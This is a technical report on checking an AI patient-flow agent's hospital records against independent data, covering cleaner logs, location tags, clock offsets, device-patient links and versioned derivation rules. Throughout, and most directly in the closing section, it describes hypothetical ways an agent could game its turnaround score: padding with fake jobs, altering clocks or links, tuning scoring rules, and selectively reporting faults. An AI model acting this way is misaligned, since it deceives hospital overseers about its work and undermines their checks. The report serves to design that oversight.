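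BedWatch's maker offers this report to help hospitals find slow wards, where people make the entries, but it also works well for checking an agent's entries. Cleaners and porters have little reason to make the agent look late, and they can mark a bed whatever the ADT record shows. Nurses and administrators can mark beds too (Jourdan, 2014, *BedWatch Features Update*). A hospital has to make sure that its agent can't, or the agent could enter both of the times that the report compares.

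The agent's read access can also weaken the report. If the agent sees the cleaner's mark at 12:31 and enters the discharge at 12:32, the report shows a delay of one minute. That delay measures only how fast the agent reacts to the cleaner. The patient had left 11 minutes before the cleaner marked the bed, so the agent actually entered the discharge 12 minutes after the patient left.

BedWatch offers a filter for long gaps, set by default at 240 minutes, because some may be false positives. For example, a cleaner could have marked the wrong bed. For an audit, the hospital should list these gaps separately instead of discarding them, since a discharge that the agent missed altogether would also produce a very long gap.

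### When workers press the buttons

The recorded times for the later stages of a job are only as accurate as the workers' button presses. There seems to be no good published comparison of cleaners' button presses with times recorded by an observer. In an abstract listed under the unrelated title *Developing a Measles Flagging System within the Electronic Health Record*, Battjes, Teska and Nankoosingh (2026) note that even the time cleaning takes rarely appears in the literature. They observed 91 discharge cleans in three US hospitals, but the abstract reports no comparison with dispatch times.

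Indirect evidence suggests that workers often report late. Vocera's *EVS solution overview* describes cleaners' status updates as irregular because logging in to a workstation takes time. Vocera sells a remedy, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the University of Utah's experience is consistent with it. Cleaners there had to make a phone call of 30 to 60 seconds about every discharged room until the hospital gave them tablets, which saved the team two to three hours a day.

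The clearest sign of late entry comes from a task app used by doctors, nurses and pharmacists at an Australian hospital. Hettiachchi, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Team Dynamics in Hospital Workflows*, collected more than 300,000 task records and removed those with zero minutes between acceptance and completion. In most of these, the worker had finished the task before accepting it in the app. Removing them makes sense in a study of teamwork, but a hospital checking an agent should keep them, because a cleaning job recorded as lasting zero minutes has at least one wrong time and may not have happened.

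Cleaners may also record several completions in one batch. If a cleaner finishes three rooms at 14:10, 14:40 and 15:15 and presses "complete" for all of them at 15:20, the recorded completions are 70, 40 and 5 minutes late. Each record looks plausible by itself, but three completions by one person in the same minute suggest batching.

Suspicious patterns can turn up in very small samples. *Enhancement of Intra-hospital patient transfer in medical center hospital* prints 19 rows of a transport log. In 16 of them the porter departs exactly one minute after the request, and in 17 the job finishes exactly one minute after arrival. Real work is rarely so regular, so a person or a program probably filled in some of the times by rule. The log also shows one porter finishing a job at the exit and leaving the emergency department on the next job at the same time, 9:38. The trip between the two places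 had just taken two minutes, so at least one of those times is probably slightly wrong.

An auditor also needs to see which records lack times, since the blanks may cluster in one ward or one shift. A study of typical performance can leave out these records or fill in the blanks without much harm. At Quzhou Hospital, Jiang and colleagues left out 503 of 15,443 transport requests in one month (3.3 percent) because they lacked essential times. Ghrayeb and colleagues filled the few blanks in Kishwaukee's data with averages.

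These are people's habits, so putting an agent in charge of requests won't remove them. It may change them, though, for example if the agent sends reminders or presses workers to close jobs quickly.

### Confirming that a worker was there

Hospitals can check a worker's entry against a badge or a scan. *Real-Time Location Systems* (Kataria, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) explains that porters at Medanta, a large hospital near Delhi, carry Bluetooth tags so that the software can send the nearest porter. The porter still reports the end of each job by pressing a button on the tag. A hospital with such a system could check whether the tag was near the destination when the porter pressed the button. Medanta's beacons have a range of 20 meters, which is enough to confirm the right department but not the right room.

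Phones may be able to do some of this without extra tags. *Task phase recognition and task progress estimation for highly mobile workers* (Stisen, Blunck and colleagues, 2017) used motion sensors and hospital Wi-Fi to infer which of a job's four phases a worker was in. The method scored 89.2 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed and false detections, but the test covered only 83 tasks by eight workers. The method also used the schedule in the task-management software, which an auditor would have to leave out if the agent had written it.

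Barcode scans are simpler. *Applying the Toyota production system* proposes scanning the patient's and the worker's barcodes at each checkpoint on the way to surgery, so that the computer records the time. For cleaning, the hospital can fix a code to the wall beside each bed. A code on a loose sheet is much weaker evidence, because anyone holding it can scan it wherever the patient is. In the Irish trial, the scanners couldn't read the barcodes from one admissions unit, so Noonan and colleagues made separate codes of this kind to release those patients' beds.

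Housekeepers in that trial scanned very reliably until the system shut down for four days, but less reliably after it restarted. Retraining fixed the problem. A hospital should therefore check its scanning rate after every outage before blaming the agent for missing entries.

### Departures without jobs, and jobs without departures

Once the hospital has a record of departures that doesn't depend on the agent, it can try to match each departure to a cleaning job. Every vacated bed needs cleaning, so a departure without a job is worth checking. The agent may have missed the departure, or ward staff may have cleaned the bed themselves.

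A missing transport job means much less, because many patients leave without a porter. In a three-week trial at Medanta before the tags arrived, porters failed to answer 175 of 285 calls, and some patients and their companions took wheelchairs down in the elevators themselves. At Quzhou Hospital, 17 percent of transport workers still worked outside the online system in 2024.

Jobs without departures also have innocent causes. SUNY Downstate's software uses a special color to mark a bed when someone has opened and completed a cleaning request while the patient was still in it. Porters at Medanta can create tasks for themselves to block out time for breaks. But jobs without departures can distort an agent's score. If 20 real turnarounds average 79 minutes and the agent also opens five jobs for beds that are already clean, each closed after 10 minutes, the average drops to about 65 minutes.

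Comparing totals isn't enough to find such cases. Suppose a hospital counts 200 departures and 196 cleaning jobs in a week, which looks like four missing jobs. If only 188 departures match a job, then 12 departures have no job and 8 jobs have no departure, so the hospital has 20 cases to look into.

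## Matching clocks and patient identities across systems

To match a departure with a cleaning job, a hospital needs its systems to agree on the time and on which patient was in the bed, and often they don't. The location server, the monitor and the EHR can each faithfully record the same departure, yet log it ten minutes apart or under different patients. A hospital that doesn't correct for this will attribute errors to its flow agent that the agent didn't make, and may miss some that it did.

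### Several times for one departure

Even if every clock is right, a single event produces several times. Kirkendall, Ni and colleagues (2019), in *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support*, describe the ones an EHR keeps. The action time is when the event happened, according to whoever entered it. The file time is when the system saved the entry. If somebody later changes the entry, the change has an amending time too. Messages between systems add a receipt time. The example patient's departure might leave this trail, with invented seconds:

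| Time on Thursday | Kind of time | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 12:20:00 | Event | Patient leaves the room |
| 12:20:15 | Device | Location server registers the departure |
| 12:20:18 | Receipt | Hospital's own store receives the location record |
| 12:40 | Action | Departure time that the agent enters |
| 12:41 | File | EHR saves the agent's entry |
| 15:05 | Amending | Nurse corrects the departure time to 12:20 |

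Comparing the action time with the tag shows whether the agent's record is accurate, and here the action time is 20 minutes late. The file time shows how promptly the agent acted, because the bed board can't change until the agent files the record. If the agent had entered 12:20 at 12:41, the record would be accurate but the cleaner would still have heard late. A hospital that compared the tag with the file time would wrongly conclude that this entry was off by 21 minutes.

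The nurse's correction causes a different problem, since a report run on Friday may show only 12:20 and no sign of an error. Kirkendall and colleagues found this with medication orders, where a modified value overwrote the original in the data used for later reports. A live feed would have captured the original, so the hospital should copy the agent's entries as they arrive.

Some wrong times are easy to find because they are impossible. Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues (2022), in *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases*, cite an Australian drug and alcohol service where 834 of 9,379 admissions were recorded as starting after they ended. They also warn that software may store a missing time as zero and then read it as midnight, so a cluster of departures at exactly 00:00 may be missing times.

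### How wrong hospital clocks can be

In the best-known survey of hospital clocks, which is now old, the physician Julian Goldman examined more than 1,700 devices at four leading US hospitals. Only 3 percent showed the correct time, according to RAPS's *Will EMRs Drive Adoption of New Software Synchronization Abilities?* (2012), a news item from a society for regulatory professionals. The average error was more than 24 minutes, and 20 percent of the devices were off by at least half an hour. One ultrasound machine was 42 years behind. That machine alone would have raised the average to about nine days, so the 24-minute figure must exclude the largest errors.

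There seems to be no newer survey on that scale, so the figures may not describe hospitals today. But the cause Goldman's research program gave may well persist in older equipment. MD PnP's *Device Clock Synchronization* explains that staff set most device clocks by hand, either twice a year for daylight saving or during servicing. If they miss a device when the clocks change, it stays an hour wrong. A mismatch of almost exactly 60 minutes in the weeks after a clock change is therefore more likely to come from a device than from the agent. Storing every time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no daylight saving, prevents confusion on the autumn night when 1:30 happens twice.

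Between settings, clocks drift. Engineers measure drift in parts per million, meaning seconds gained or lost in every million seconds. Goodwin and colleagues cite a study of newborns in which a video camera and the EHR's server drifted apart at about 140 parts per million. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the daily difference is

86,400 × 0.00014 ≈ 12.1 seconds,

and a ten-minute difference takes 600 ÷ 12.1 ≈ 50 days. Over the six months between two daylight-saving changes it would reach about 37 minutes.

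Other equipment drifts less than that one camera. In *A multimodal speech-production dataset with time-aligned articulography, EEG, audio, and vocal-tract anatomy*, the clocks of two laboratory recorders drifted apart by about 33 parts per million, or 3 seconds a day. DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2022), part of the standard for medical imaging equipment, gives about 1 second a day as typical. At that rate, a clock takes more than a year and a half to be ten minutes off. A restart can introduce a larger error than months of drift, because a computer first takes its time from a battery-powered clock, and those clocks are usually off by 5 to 10 minutes, according to DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2024).

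Staff also add variation to recorded times because they read different clocks. In a survey that Goodwin and colleagues cite, half of clinicians relied on wall clocks during emergencies and 46 percent on their own timepieces. A flow agent would normally take the time from one server, so any clock error would be much the same in all its entries and easier to measure and remove. Until someone corrects it, a server clock that runs five minutes fast produces the same timestamps as an agent that records every event five minutes late.

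### Estimating an offset and correcting it

A device's offset is how far its clock is ahead of a reference clock. The hospital can estimate it from any event that both systems record. For a bedside monitor, the procedure could go like this:

1. A technician puts the monitor's clip on a finger and at the same moment taps a button on a tablet that keeps the hospital server's time.
2. The technician subtracts the tablet's time from the monitor's time to get the offset.
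3. A few weeks later, the technician repeats the test.
4. The change in offset, divided by the number of days, gives the drift.

Suppose the monitor is 200 seconds ahead on March 1 and 563 seconds ahead on March 31. Its drift is (563 − 200) ÷ 30 = 12.1 seconds a day. On March 19, 18 days after the first test, the estimated offset is

200 + 18 × 12.1 ≈ 418 seconds,

or 6 minutes 58 seconds. That day the monitor logs a patient's last pulse at 12:25:00, and the agent records that she left at 12:20. Uncorrected, the monitor shows her still connected five minutes after the agent says she had gone. The corrected time is 12:18:02, two minutes before she left, which is about when a nurse would have disconnected her.

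The correction also has some error. If each test is accurate to within 5 seconds and the drift is steady, any corrected time between the two tests is also accurate to within 5 seconds. After the second test, the uncertainty grows because small errors in the two tests make the estimated drift slightly wrong. By the end of May, about 60 days later, it could be 25 seconds. The hospital should store this uncertainty with the corrected time and use it to decide how large a mismatch deserves attention. It should also keep the uncorrected time, in case the correction turns out to be wrong.

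Drift isn't always steady, and somebody may reset the clock between tests. A third test in the middle of the month should find an offset of about 382 seconds, and a very different result would suggest a reset. Researchers who need precise agreement check far more often. *Implant-Grade Neural Sensing with Artifact-Resilient Computational Intelligence Preserves Spatial Fidelity* matched shared stretches of brain signal separately in each ten-minute segment of a 24-hour recording. A monthly test is probably enough to find an agent's 20-minute errors.

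It also helps to know which clock an exported time came from. In *Analysing multi-perspective patient-related data during laparoscopic gynaecology procedures*, a Philips monitor sent two timestamps, one from its local clock and a finer one on a separate scale, and the researchers had to check repeatedly how the two were related.

The shared events used to align the clocks must not include the agent's own entries. Suppose an analyst aligns the location server with the EHR by comparing a few hundred departures and subtracting the typical difference. If the agent records every departure 20 minutes late, this method will treat the delay as a clock error and shift the location server's times by 20 minutes. The two records will then match almost perfectly, and the check will miss the delay it was meant to find.

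A hospital can use receipt times to track a device's clock offset between tests. If a synchronized server stamps each message as it arrives, the receipt time minus the device time equals the delivery delay minus the offset. The delay can't be negative, so the day's lowest difference, which comes from the fastest message, gives a good estimate of the offset. If the monitor is 418 seconds ahead, a message that takes 1 second to arrive produces a difference of −417 seconds. A difference of +1,382 seconds means the delay was 1,382 + 418 = 1,800 seconds, probably because the device lost its connection and uploaded the reading half an hour later. A hospital that kept only receipt times would place that reading 30 minutes too late.

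### Keeping clocks together over the network

A hospital can avoid much of the work of correcting old records by synchronizing its clocks. The usual method is the Network Time Protocol (NTP), in which a computer exchanges short messages with a time server. Suppose a computer sends a request when its clock reads 12:00:00.00. The server receives it and replies at 12:00:02.05 by its own clock, and the answer arrives when the computer's clock reads 12:00:00.10. The round trip took 0.10 seconds. If each direction took half of that, the server's clock read 12:00:02.05 when the computer's read 12:00:00.05, so the computer's clock is 2 seconds slow. The computer repeats the exchange and keeps adjusting its clock.

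Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) publishes agreed ways of using existing standards. Its *Consistent Time (CT)* applies NTP to hospital systems and calls for a median error below 1 second. That is accurate enough for patient flow, but because the limit applies only to the median, up to half the errors could exceed a second by any amount. For comparing records, agreement among local clocks matters more than agreement with UTC, and DICOM treats the two as separate requirements.

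A US rule in 2012 required EHR clocks to use NTP, according to MD PnP. Goodwin and colleagues note that many medical devices still couldn't use NTP in 2022, so a hospital may have a well-synchronized EHR but poorly synchronized devices. At their hospital in Toronto, at least two clocks timestamp every reading from the critical care unit, which is a sensible arrangement for checking an agent's records.

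Somebody could also tamper with the clocks. IHE's *Maintain Time [ITI-1]* doesn't require the secure version of NTP, because it rates the running costs as too high and the risk of an intruder altering the clocks to hide a break-in as very low. That judgment is reasonable for most purposes, but a little less so with a flow agent, because setting the location server's clock 20 minutes fast would make every late departure look punctual. Denying the agent any access to time servers and clock settings is a simple precaution.

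### Linking device numbers to patients

Records from location tags and pumps contain device numbers, so even after matching the clocks, the hospital has to link each device to a patient. Each link needs a start and end time because the same device may be used for another patient later the same day.

| Source | Links the hospital needs | How they go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location tag | Tag to patient | Tag goes to a new patient before anyone updates the link |
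| Sensor in a bed frame | Sensor to bed, bed to room, bed to patient | Bed moves to another room |
| Monitor fixed to a wall | Monitor to room, room to patient | ADT record puts the patient in the room too early or too late |
| Infusion pump | Pump to patient | Staff mistype the patient's number, or move the pump without ending the link |

Staff often fail to update the links between devices and patients when a patient moves. HIMSS (2022), a health technology association, gives the example of a patient who leaves intensive care in a hurry because others are waiting for the bed. Staff then have to unlink every device at the old bedside and link those at the new one. IHE's *Point-of-Care Identity Management (PCIM)* (2017) notes that unlinking gets less attention than linking, and that failing to unlink a device can put the next patient's data in the wrong record.

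Kirkendall and colleagues measured how often the links were usable in 8,000 infusion pump records from a neonatal intensive care unit. Of these records, 76 percent had a valid patient ID, 68 percent had valid IDs for both the patient and the medication, and only 3 percent had neither. The 76 percent figure is the relevant one for checking a flow agent, because confirming that the patient was there doesn't require the medication ID.

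Ni, Lingren and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information*, studied two full years of pump records from the neonatal unit at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. They found a valid patient ID in 78 percent of 764,624 records from 2014 and 74 percent of 787,692 from 2016. Staff typed the IDs into the pumps by hand, and some entered the baby's name or left out digits. In 2016, 49 of the 148 different invalid IDs were encounter numbers, which identify a hospital visit instead of a person. In those cases, a hospital can find the patient by looking up the visit.

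"Valid" here meant that the ID belonged to some patient in the unit, not necessarily to the baby on the pump. A previous baby's ID left on the pump would have counted as valid, so the true share of correct links is lower than these figures by an unknown amount. If software or an agent fills in the ID from the EHR, typing errors should mostly disappear, but a wrong link will nearly always look valid.

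### A late tag and a moving bed

Suppose the patient with the broken hip hands in her tag as she leaves at 12:20. A clerk gives it to a new patient at 13:00 but doesn't update the link between tag and patient until 13:30. For that half hour, the new patient's pings go into the old patient's record. Software that treats the last ping in a record as the departure time puts the old patient's departure at 13:30, so the agent's entry of 12:40 looks 50 minutes early when it was 20 minutes late. The new patient's record is missing its first half hour, so a correct arrival entry of 13:00 looks half an hour early.

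One missed update has produced two mismatches, and neither is the agent's fault. They are easy to recognize together because they involve the same tag and meet at the same minute. The hospital should check for such pairs before investigating the agent.

A bed that moves with its patient causes a similar confusion. When porters move a patient from room 6 to another ward in her own bed, the sensor in the frame keeps registering the bed as occupied. If the link table still places that bed in room 6, she appears never to have left, and the agent's correct record of the transfer looks false. A location tag on the frame can keep the bed's room up to date. The wall monitor in room 6 stays there, so its link to the patient must be updated instead.

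### Who maintains the links

Hospitals commonly use the ADT record to decide which patient is on a fixed monitor, although IHE's *Point-of-Care Identity Management (PCIM)* (2026) observes that ADT messages often lag behind events at the bedside. The specification, still in trial use, defines messages for reporting links between patients and devices, correcting them and passing them to other systems. In one of its examples, a link starts when a patient is transferred into a bed with a fixed device. If someone changes the transfer time, the system should change the link's start time to match.

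That is sensible for charting, but it can defeat a check on an agent. The example patient reached her ward bed at 17:15 on Monday. Suppose a nurse connected her to a wall monitor at 17:18 and the agent recorded her arrival as 17:35. The link also starts at 17:35, so the first 17 minutes of readings are not assigned to any patient. Her first named reading, at 17:35, then appears to confirm the agent's time. A hospital can find these cases by searching the minutes just before each link begins for a plausible pulse from a bed recorded as empty.

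An agent that can write links can therefore affect every later comparison without changing any device readings. The agent may legitimately assign beds, but an assignment is only a plan. The link should begin when somebody at the bedside scans the patient's wristband and the device, and the agent's account should not have permission to create, change or end it. In its specification, IHE also prefers that a person who can see both the patient and the device confirm the link.

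Location systems can link monitors to patients automatically, as HIMSS describes, which should reduce the number of links that staff miss. But the link then depends on the patient's tag, so the monitor is no longer an independent check on the tag. If a patient's tag ends up in the wrong room, the software may link her to the wrong monitor.

IHE leaves authentication and auditing of these messages to each hospital, and it doesn't cover searches of past links. The hospital therefore has to decide which accounts may send the messages. It also has to extend its stored history of tag links to the other devices and keep the original version of every corrected link. Simple rules can flag doubtful links. The 2017 paper suggests looking for a device that is linked to a patient but has sent no data for a long time, and for a patient linked to monitors in two fixed places at once.

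## Turning location signals into patient-flow milestones

Once a hospital has synchronised its clocks and corrected its device links, it has a list of tags, places and times. The list doesn't show when a patient was discharged or a bed was vacated, because no sensor detects either event. A receiver can detect a tag in a corridor, but the patient wearing it might be going home, going for an X-ray or taking a short walk.

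Researchers have given this step less attention than it needs. Namaki Araghi, Fontanili and colleagues, in *Interpretation of Patients’ Location Data*, note that location logs show where tags are, not what people are doing. They reviewed 31 works on location data from 2015 to 2019 and found only four that dealt with interpreting it, including one of their own. *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar gap between low-level events and the activities they belong to, which makes it harder to use the standard methods for checking whether a process went as planned.

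A hospital uses a configurable derivation rule to turn a series of pings or device readings into a milestone. Different reasonable rules can give different times for the same departure, and therefore different bed turnaround times.

### The parts of a rule

Namaki Araghi and colleagues use a very simple rule, in which an activity starts when someone enters a zone and ends when that person leaves it. Their software pairs an entry with an exit from the same zone by the same tag. Without both, it records no activity, so a patient whose exit the receivers missed is missing from the results.

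A rule for timing departures usually needs five parts:

- The zone is the area that counts as the patient's room. If her bathroom has its own receiver and the zone leaves it out, every shower looks like a departure.
- The minimum stay is how long a tag must remain in a zone before the software counts the patient as being there. It stops a patient who looks in on a neighbor from occupying two rooms.
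- The allowed interruption is how long a tag can be away before the software ends the stay.
- The order of zones is the route the software expects, such as room, corridor, exit.
- The dating decides which moment becomes the recorded time. It can be the first signal of the event, or the later moment when the software has waited long enough to confirm it.

Rules about the order of zones need care. In *Process Mining Methodology for Health Process Tracking Using Real-Time Indoor Location Systems*, Fernandez-Llatas, Lizondo and colleagues (2015) tracked 3,613 surgical patients at a hospital in Valencia. About 96 percent of those who entered the preparation area went on to surgery, but two went straight to recovery. One of them had suffered a complication during preparation, so staff canceled the operation and kept the patient in recovery for a while. A rule that allowed only preparation, surgery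 and recovery, in that order, would have misclassified this path as a tracking error.

### Four departure times for one patient

The patient in the cleaning example left her room at about 14:21, and her bed was ready at 15:40. Suppose she was in Room 12 and her tag moved as follows:

| Time | Where receivers detect the tag |
|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | Room 12 |
| 14:04:10 | Corridor |
| 14:05:00 | Room 12 |
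| 14:21:30 | Corridor |
| From 14:31:00 | Tag return box |

She steps out for 50 seconds, perhaps to look for her nurse, comes back, and later leaves for good. Here is what different rules make of it:

| Rule | Departure | Bed turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| First ping outside | 14:04:10 | 95 min 50 s |
| Outside for ten minutes, dated from the start | 14:21:30 | 78 min 30 s |
| Tag returned | 14:31:00 | 69 min 0 s |
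| Outside for ten minutes, dated from confirmation | 14:31:30 | 68 min 30 s |

The longest and shortest turnarounds differ by more than 27 minutes, although the bed was ready at the same time in every case.

The "first ping outside" rule records a short walk as a departure. The ten-minute rule avoids this, and any wait longer than 50 seconds would give the same result here, 14:21:30, as long as the rule dates the departure from the start of the absence. The choice of dating matters much more than the length of the wait, because dating from confirmation makes every departure ten minutes later and every turnaround ten minutes shorter.

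Vendors have a practical reason to use the confirmation time. At 14:21:30 the data can't yet show that the patient won't come back, so a system that calls cleaners automatically has to wait or risk sending one to an occupied room. Nobody calculates the score until later, so it doesn't have to use the confirmation time. A hospital can use one rule for calling cleaners and another for measuring turnaround, but it shouldn't record the time of the call as the official departure time.

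The ten-minute rule still fails if the patient goes for a 25-minute X-ray. One remedy is to wait until the tag reaches the return box and then find the last time it left the room. This gives 14:21:30 for this patient and ignores any earlier X-ray. However, the time isn't available until the tag reaches the box, and it is wrong if the patient leaves her tag on the bedside table and a nurse carries it to the box an hour later.

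### Rules based on tag return

*Hospital Bed Event Notification* (Acharya, Barrett and colleagues, 2020), a patent owned by the patient-flow company TeleTracking, describes two ways to detect a discharge. In the first, staff remove the patient's tag and put it in a drop box, whose sensor detects tags inside the box but not beside it. The software then marks the bed as vacated. In the second, the patient wears the tag to an exit, and the software checks whether a doctor has ordered her discharge. If there is no order, the software keeps the bed marked as occupied, so a patient who goes to the front door for air doesn't lose her bed.

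The patent's rules for arrivals are riskier for checking a flow agent. One version counts a bed as occupied when the tag is in the bed assigned to that patient, and generally not when it is in a different bed. Another waits until the tag has been in the bed for a set time, but ignores the new patient if the bed board still shows somebody else there. A flow agent may write both the assignment and the board. If it assigns bed 14 and a nurse puts the patient in bed 15, the location system may record no arrival because of the agent's entry, even though the rule hasn't changed. A hospital should therefore list every input to a rule and, in the version it uses for checking, leave out any input the agent can write.

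Healthcare IT News' *RTLS helps Texas hospital save big time* describes a 150-bed San Antonio hospital's use of TeleTracking's drop boxes. The hospital reported that staff learned of empty beds about 2 hours 40 minutes sooner than through manual entry in the EHR. More than 90 percent of patients wore tags, and more than 4,000 were discharged through this process in a year. The hospital also reported gaining 2,339 hours over the year, but that is about 35 minutes per discharge, so the gain of 2 hours 40 minutes probably doesn't apply to every discharge.

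Even the smaller gain is useful for getting beds cleaned. But the system can't detect when a patient leaves her room, because the hospital installed the equipment only at seven entrances and exits. The measured turnaround therefore leaves out the trip to the door, which took nine and a half minutes for the patient in Room 12. If a patient waits an hour in a discharge lounge with her tag on, the turnaround could be negative, because the cleaner may finish before the tag reaches the box. Negative values are easy to find, but a turnaround that is merely too short can be mistaken for good work.

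### How studies choose their settings

The settings depend on what researchers want to count. Vilendrer, Lough and colleagues (2022), in *Nursing Workflow Change in a COVID-19 Inpatient Unit*, tracked nurses' visits to patients at a hospital in the western United States. The location system excluded stays of 5 seconds or less. The sensor could briefly lose a nurse who turned away from it, so the researchers merged detections of the same nurse in the same room if they were within 30 seconds of each other.

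Suppose the system detects a nurse from 10:00:00 to 10:02:00 and again from 10:02:20 to 10:05:00. Merging the detections gives one visit of 5 minutes, while keeping them separate gives two visits that total 4 minutes 40 seconds. Merging would also record a single visit if the nurse had really left for 20 seconds to fetch something.

The study found that nurses on the COVID-19 unit made fewer but longer visits than before the pandemic, while their total time with each patient mostly changed no more than it did on other units. Raising the maximum gap for merging detections into one visit from 30 seconds to 5 minutes in March 2020 would have produced much the same pattern, even if the nurses had changed nothing. The researchers describe a single rule for the whole year, so such a change doesn't explain their finding.

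Other studies use quite different limits. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals*, the disaster exercise study, counted a staff member as in contact with a patient if their tags were less than a meter apart for at least one second. Samama and Patarot (2023), in *An IoT-Based GeoData Production System Deployed in a Hospital*, timed stretchers from when they left one area to their first detection at the destination. The average error was about ten seconds on trips of 2 to 7 minutes. Departures were harder to time than arrivals, which is a drawback for measuring bed turnaround because it starts with a departure.

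Few studies test their settings as carefully as *Measuring Mobility and Room Occupancy in Clinical Settings* (Marini, Tag and colleagues, 2020). A researcher carried Bluetooth beacons around the operating ward of an Australian hospital in 18 sessions of about 15 minutes, logging the true location each time. The team then used software to smooth the recorded signals over periods of 2 to 60 seconds. Smoothing over 15 seconds worked best, scoring 96 percent on a measure that compares the recorded series of rooms with the true one. Shorter periods lowered the score by up to 10 percent, while a 60-second period could miss a 20-second visit. The team chose the period and calculated the score from the same recordings, so 96 percent is probably slightly too high. The researcher also kept moving, unlike most patients.

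Choi and colleagues chose the limits for their Ugandan data after looking at the raw records. They set the 12-hour cutoff, for example, to catch beacons that stayed active after a patient left and were detected again the next day under the same patient. The choice was reasonable, and they published the code so others can rerun it. But a hospital that chose its limits after seeing the agent's scores would find it hard to be impartial.

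The order of the steps also affects the result. Suppose a patient sits near a wall for half an hour and her tag appears to switch rooms every 40 seconds. If the software deletes stays under 60 seconds before merging the two rooms, it deletes the whole half hour. If it merges the rooms first, it records one half-hour stay. A written rule therefore has to give the order of its steps as well as its limits.

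Some rules combine two tags. Musser and colleagues counted a patient's time in an exam room as care if a member of staff was there too, and as waiting otherwise. A hospital could time the start of cleaning in a similar way, by requiring a cleaner's badge in the room and the patient's tag outside it. But a rule with two conditions can fail in two ways. With the Michigan system's accuracy of 80.6 percent for patients and 79.1 percent for staff, and independent errors, both locations are right only

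0.806 × 0.791 ≈ 0.64,

or 64 percent of the time.

### Inferring moves from probabilities

The Michigan figures already include the help of a hidden Markov model, which uses probabilities in place of fixed limits. The 50 seconds in the corridor show how it works. Suppose the system reports the patient's location every ten seconds, so that five reports in a row place her in the corridor. One report in five is wrong, and between any two reports there is a 1 percent chance that she moves. Six intervals separate the last report from the room and the next one. The model compares two explanations:

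- She stayed in the room and all five reports were wrong: 0.2⁵ × 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.00030.
- She went out and came back, and all five were right: 0.8⁵ × 0.01² × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.00003.

Staying is about ten times as likely, so the model keeps her in the room. It misses the walk but avoids a false departure. When she leaves at 14:21:30, each further report from the corridor makes staying four times less likely compared with leaving. By the fourth report, at 14:22:00, the model places her in the corridor from 14:21:30. It detects the move in 30 seconds, while the fixed rule takes ten minutes. However, the model shows only that she is in the corridor, so the hospital still needs a rule to distinguish a discharge from a trip for an X-ray.

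The answer also depends on probabilities that few people will look at. If the chance of moving is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, going out and coming back becomes nearly three times as likely as staying, and the model records the walk. Anyone with the list of pings can check the ten-minute rule by hand, but an auditor checking the model also needs its probabilities and the software that applies them. Engineers often estimate those probabilities from past data, so a routine update can change departure times even though nobody has written a new rule.

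A model can give a probability for each milestone it infers. *Process Mining on Distributed Data Sources* (Weisenseel, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) calls the interpretation of hospital location data "inherently uncertain" and suggests attaching notes, such as confidence scores, to unusual data and keeping those notes through every later step. A hospital could store each inferred departure with its probability and have a person review the doubtful ones.

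Process mining is a family of methods that reconstruct the steps of a process from its logs. In Valencia, Fernandez-Llatas and colleagues' software reduced 39,364 location events to 16,009 changes of area and drew the usual paths between stages such as preparation, surgery and recovery. Users at the hospital could group rooms and filter out stays above or below a chosen length. These options are useful for exploring where patients wait, but they would be a problem for judging an agent, because two managers could get different results from the same month's data.

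In *Process Mining Dashboard in Operating Rooms*, Martinez-Millana, Lizondo and colleagues (2019) asked ten of the Valencia staff which of the software's features mattered most. Technical staff cared more than managers or clinicians about information on data cleaning, and only technical staff wanted a list of the cases behind each diagram. The survey was very small, but the people who act on a turnaround figure may well be the least likely to ask how the software produced it.

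### Controlling changes to the rules

Suppose a hospital's average turnaround in June is 82 minutes, with the ten-minute rule dating events from the start of the ten minutes. On July 1, the flow agent begins work and a software update switches the dating to the time of confirmation. July's average is 72 minutes, so the agent appears to have saved ten minutes per bed when it has saved none.

The hospital can avoid this by treating the rules as part of the scoring system:

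1. Staff write each rule down, with its limits and the order of its steps, before anyone sees the results it will produce.
2. Every rule has a version number, and the software stores that number with each milestone.
3. Only the rule's owner, from outside the flow team, can approve a change, and the owner records the reason and the starting date.
4. Before a change takes effect, the owner replays old raw pings through both versions and compares the results.
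5. The hospital keeps the old results and recalculates earlier months under the new version, so that comparisons over time use a single rule.

In the example, replaying June's pings through the new version would give 72 minutes for June as well, and the improvement would vanish.

A replay shows how much a change matters, but not which version is closer to the truth. To find that out, the hospital needs someone to watch and time some departures, just as Marini and colleagues needed a researcher with a log. With 100 observed departures, the owner could use 50 to choose the limits and the other 50 to test them, so that the test doesn't make the limits look more accurate than they are.

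The hospital can replay only the data it has stored. In the nursing study, the location system never recorded stays of 5 seconds or less, so nobody could later try a limit of 2 seconds. Vilendrer and colleagues also used sensitivity settings from the original installation without rechecking them. If a technician moves a receiver or changes its sensitivity, the pings change, and replaying them can't undo that. The version history should therefore include the receivers' positions and settings.

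Published location studies seem to include little about who may change such settings once a system is running. These controls come from ordinary accounting and software practice, not from evidence that they work in hospitals.

### When the agent can tune the rules

A flow agent that can edit the rules can improve its recorded turnaround by ten minutes with one change to how events are dated. This is the most direct kind of reward tampering, because the agent alters the formula that computes its score. It may not look like cheating. For example, an agent told to improve data quality might try dozens of limits on last month's pings and recommend the set that produces the fewest long turnarounds, reasoning that long ones are probably errors.

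Letting the agent only propose changes is safer, but it can still bias the score by choosing which changes to propose, even if every proposal is correct. Say a hospital has 20 equally busy rooms. In ten of them, a badly drawn zone makes recorded departures 4 minutes early, so turnaround looks 4 minutes too long. In the other ten, recorded departures are 4 minutes late and turnaround looks 4 minutes too short, so the errors cancel out and the average is right. If the agent reports only the rooms where its turnaround looks too long, and the owner fixes them, the average becomes 2 minutes too short.

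Such reports are useful because an agent that watches every bed may be the first to notice that a zone leaves out a bathroom. But whenever the agent reports a fault, the owner should check all the rooms for errors in both directions. The owner should also judge any proposed change against observed departures, without seeing how it affects the agent's score.

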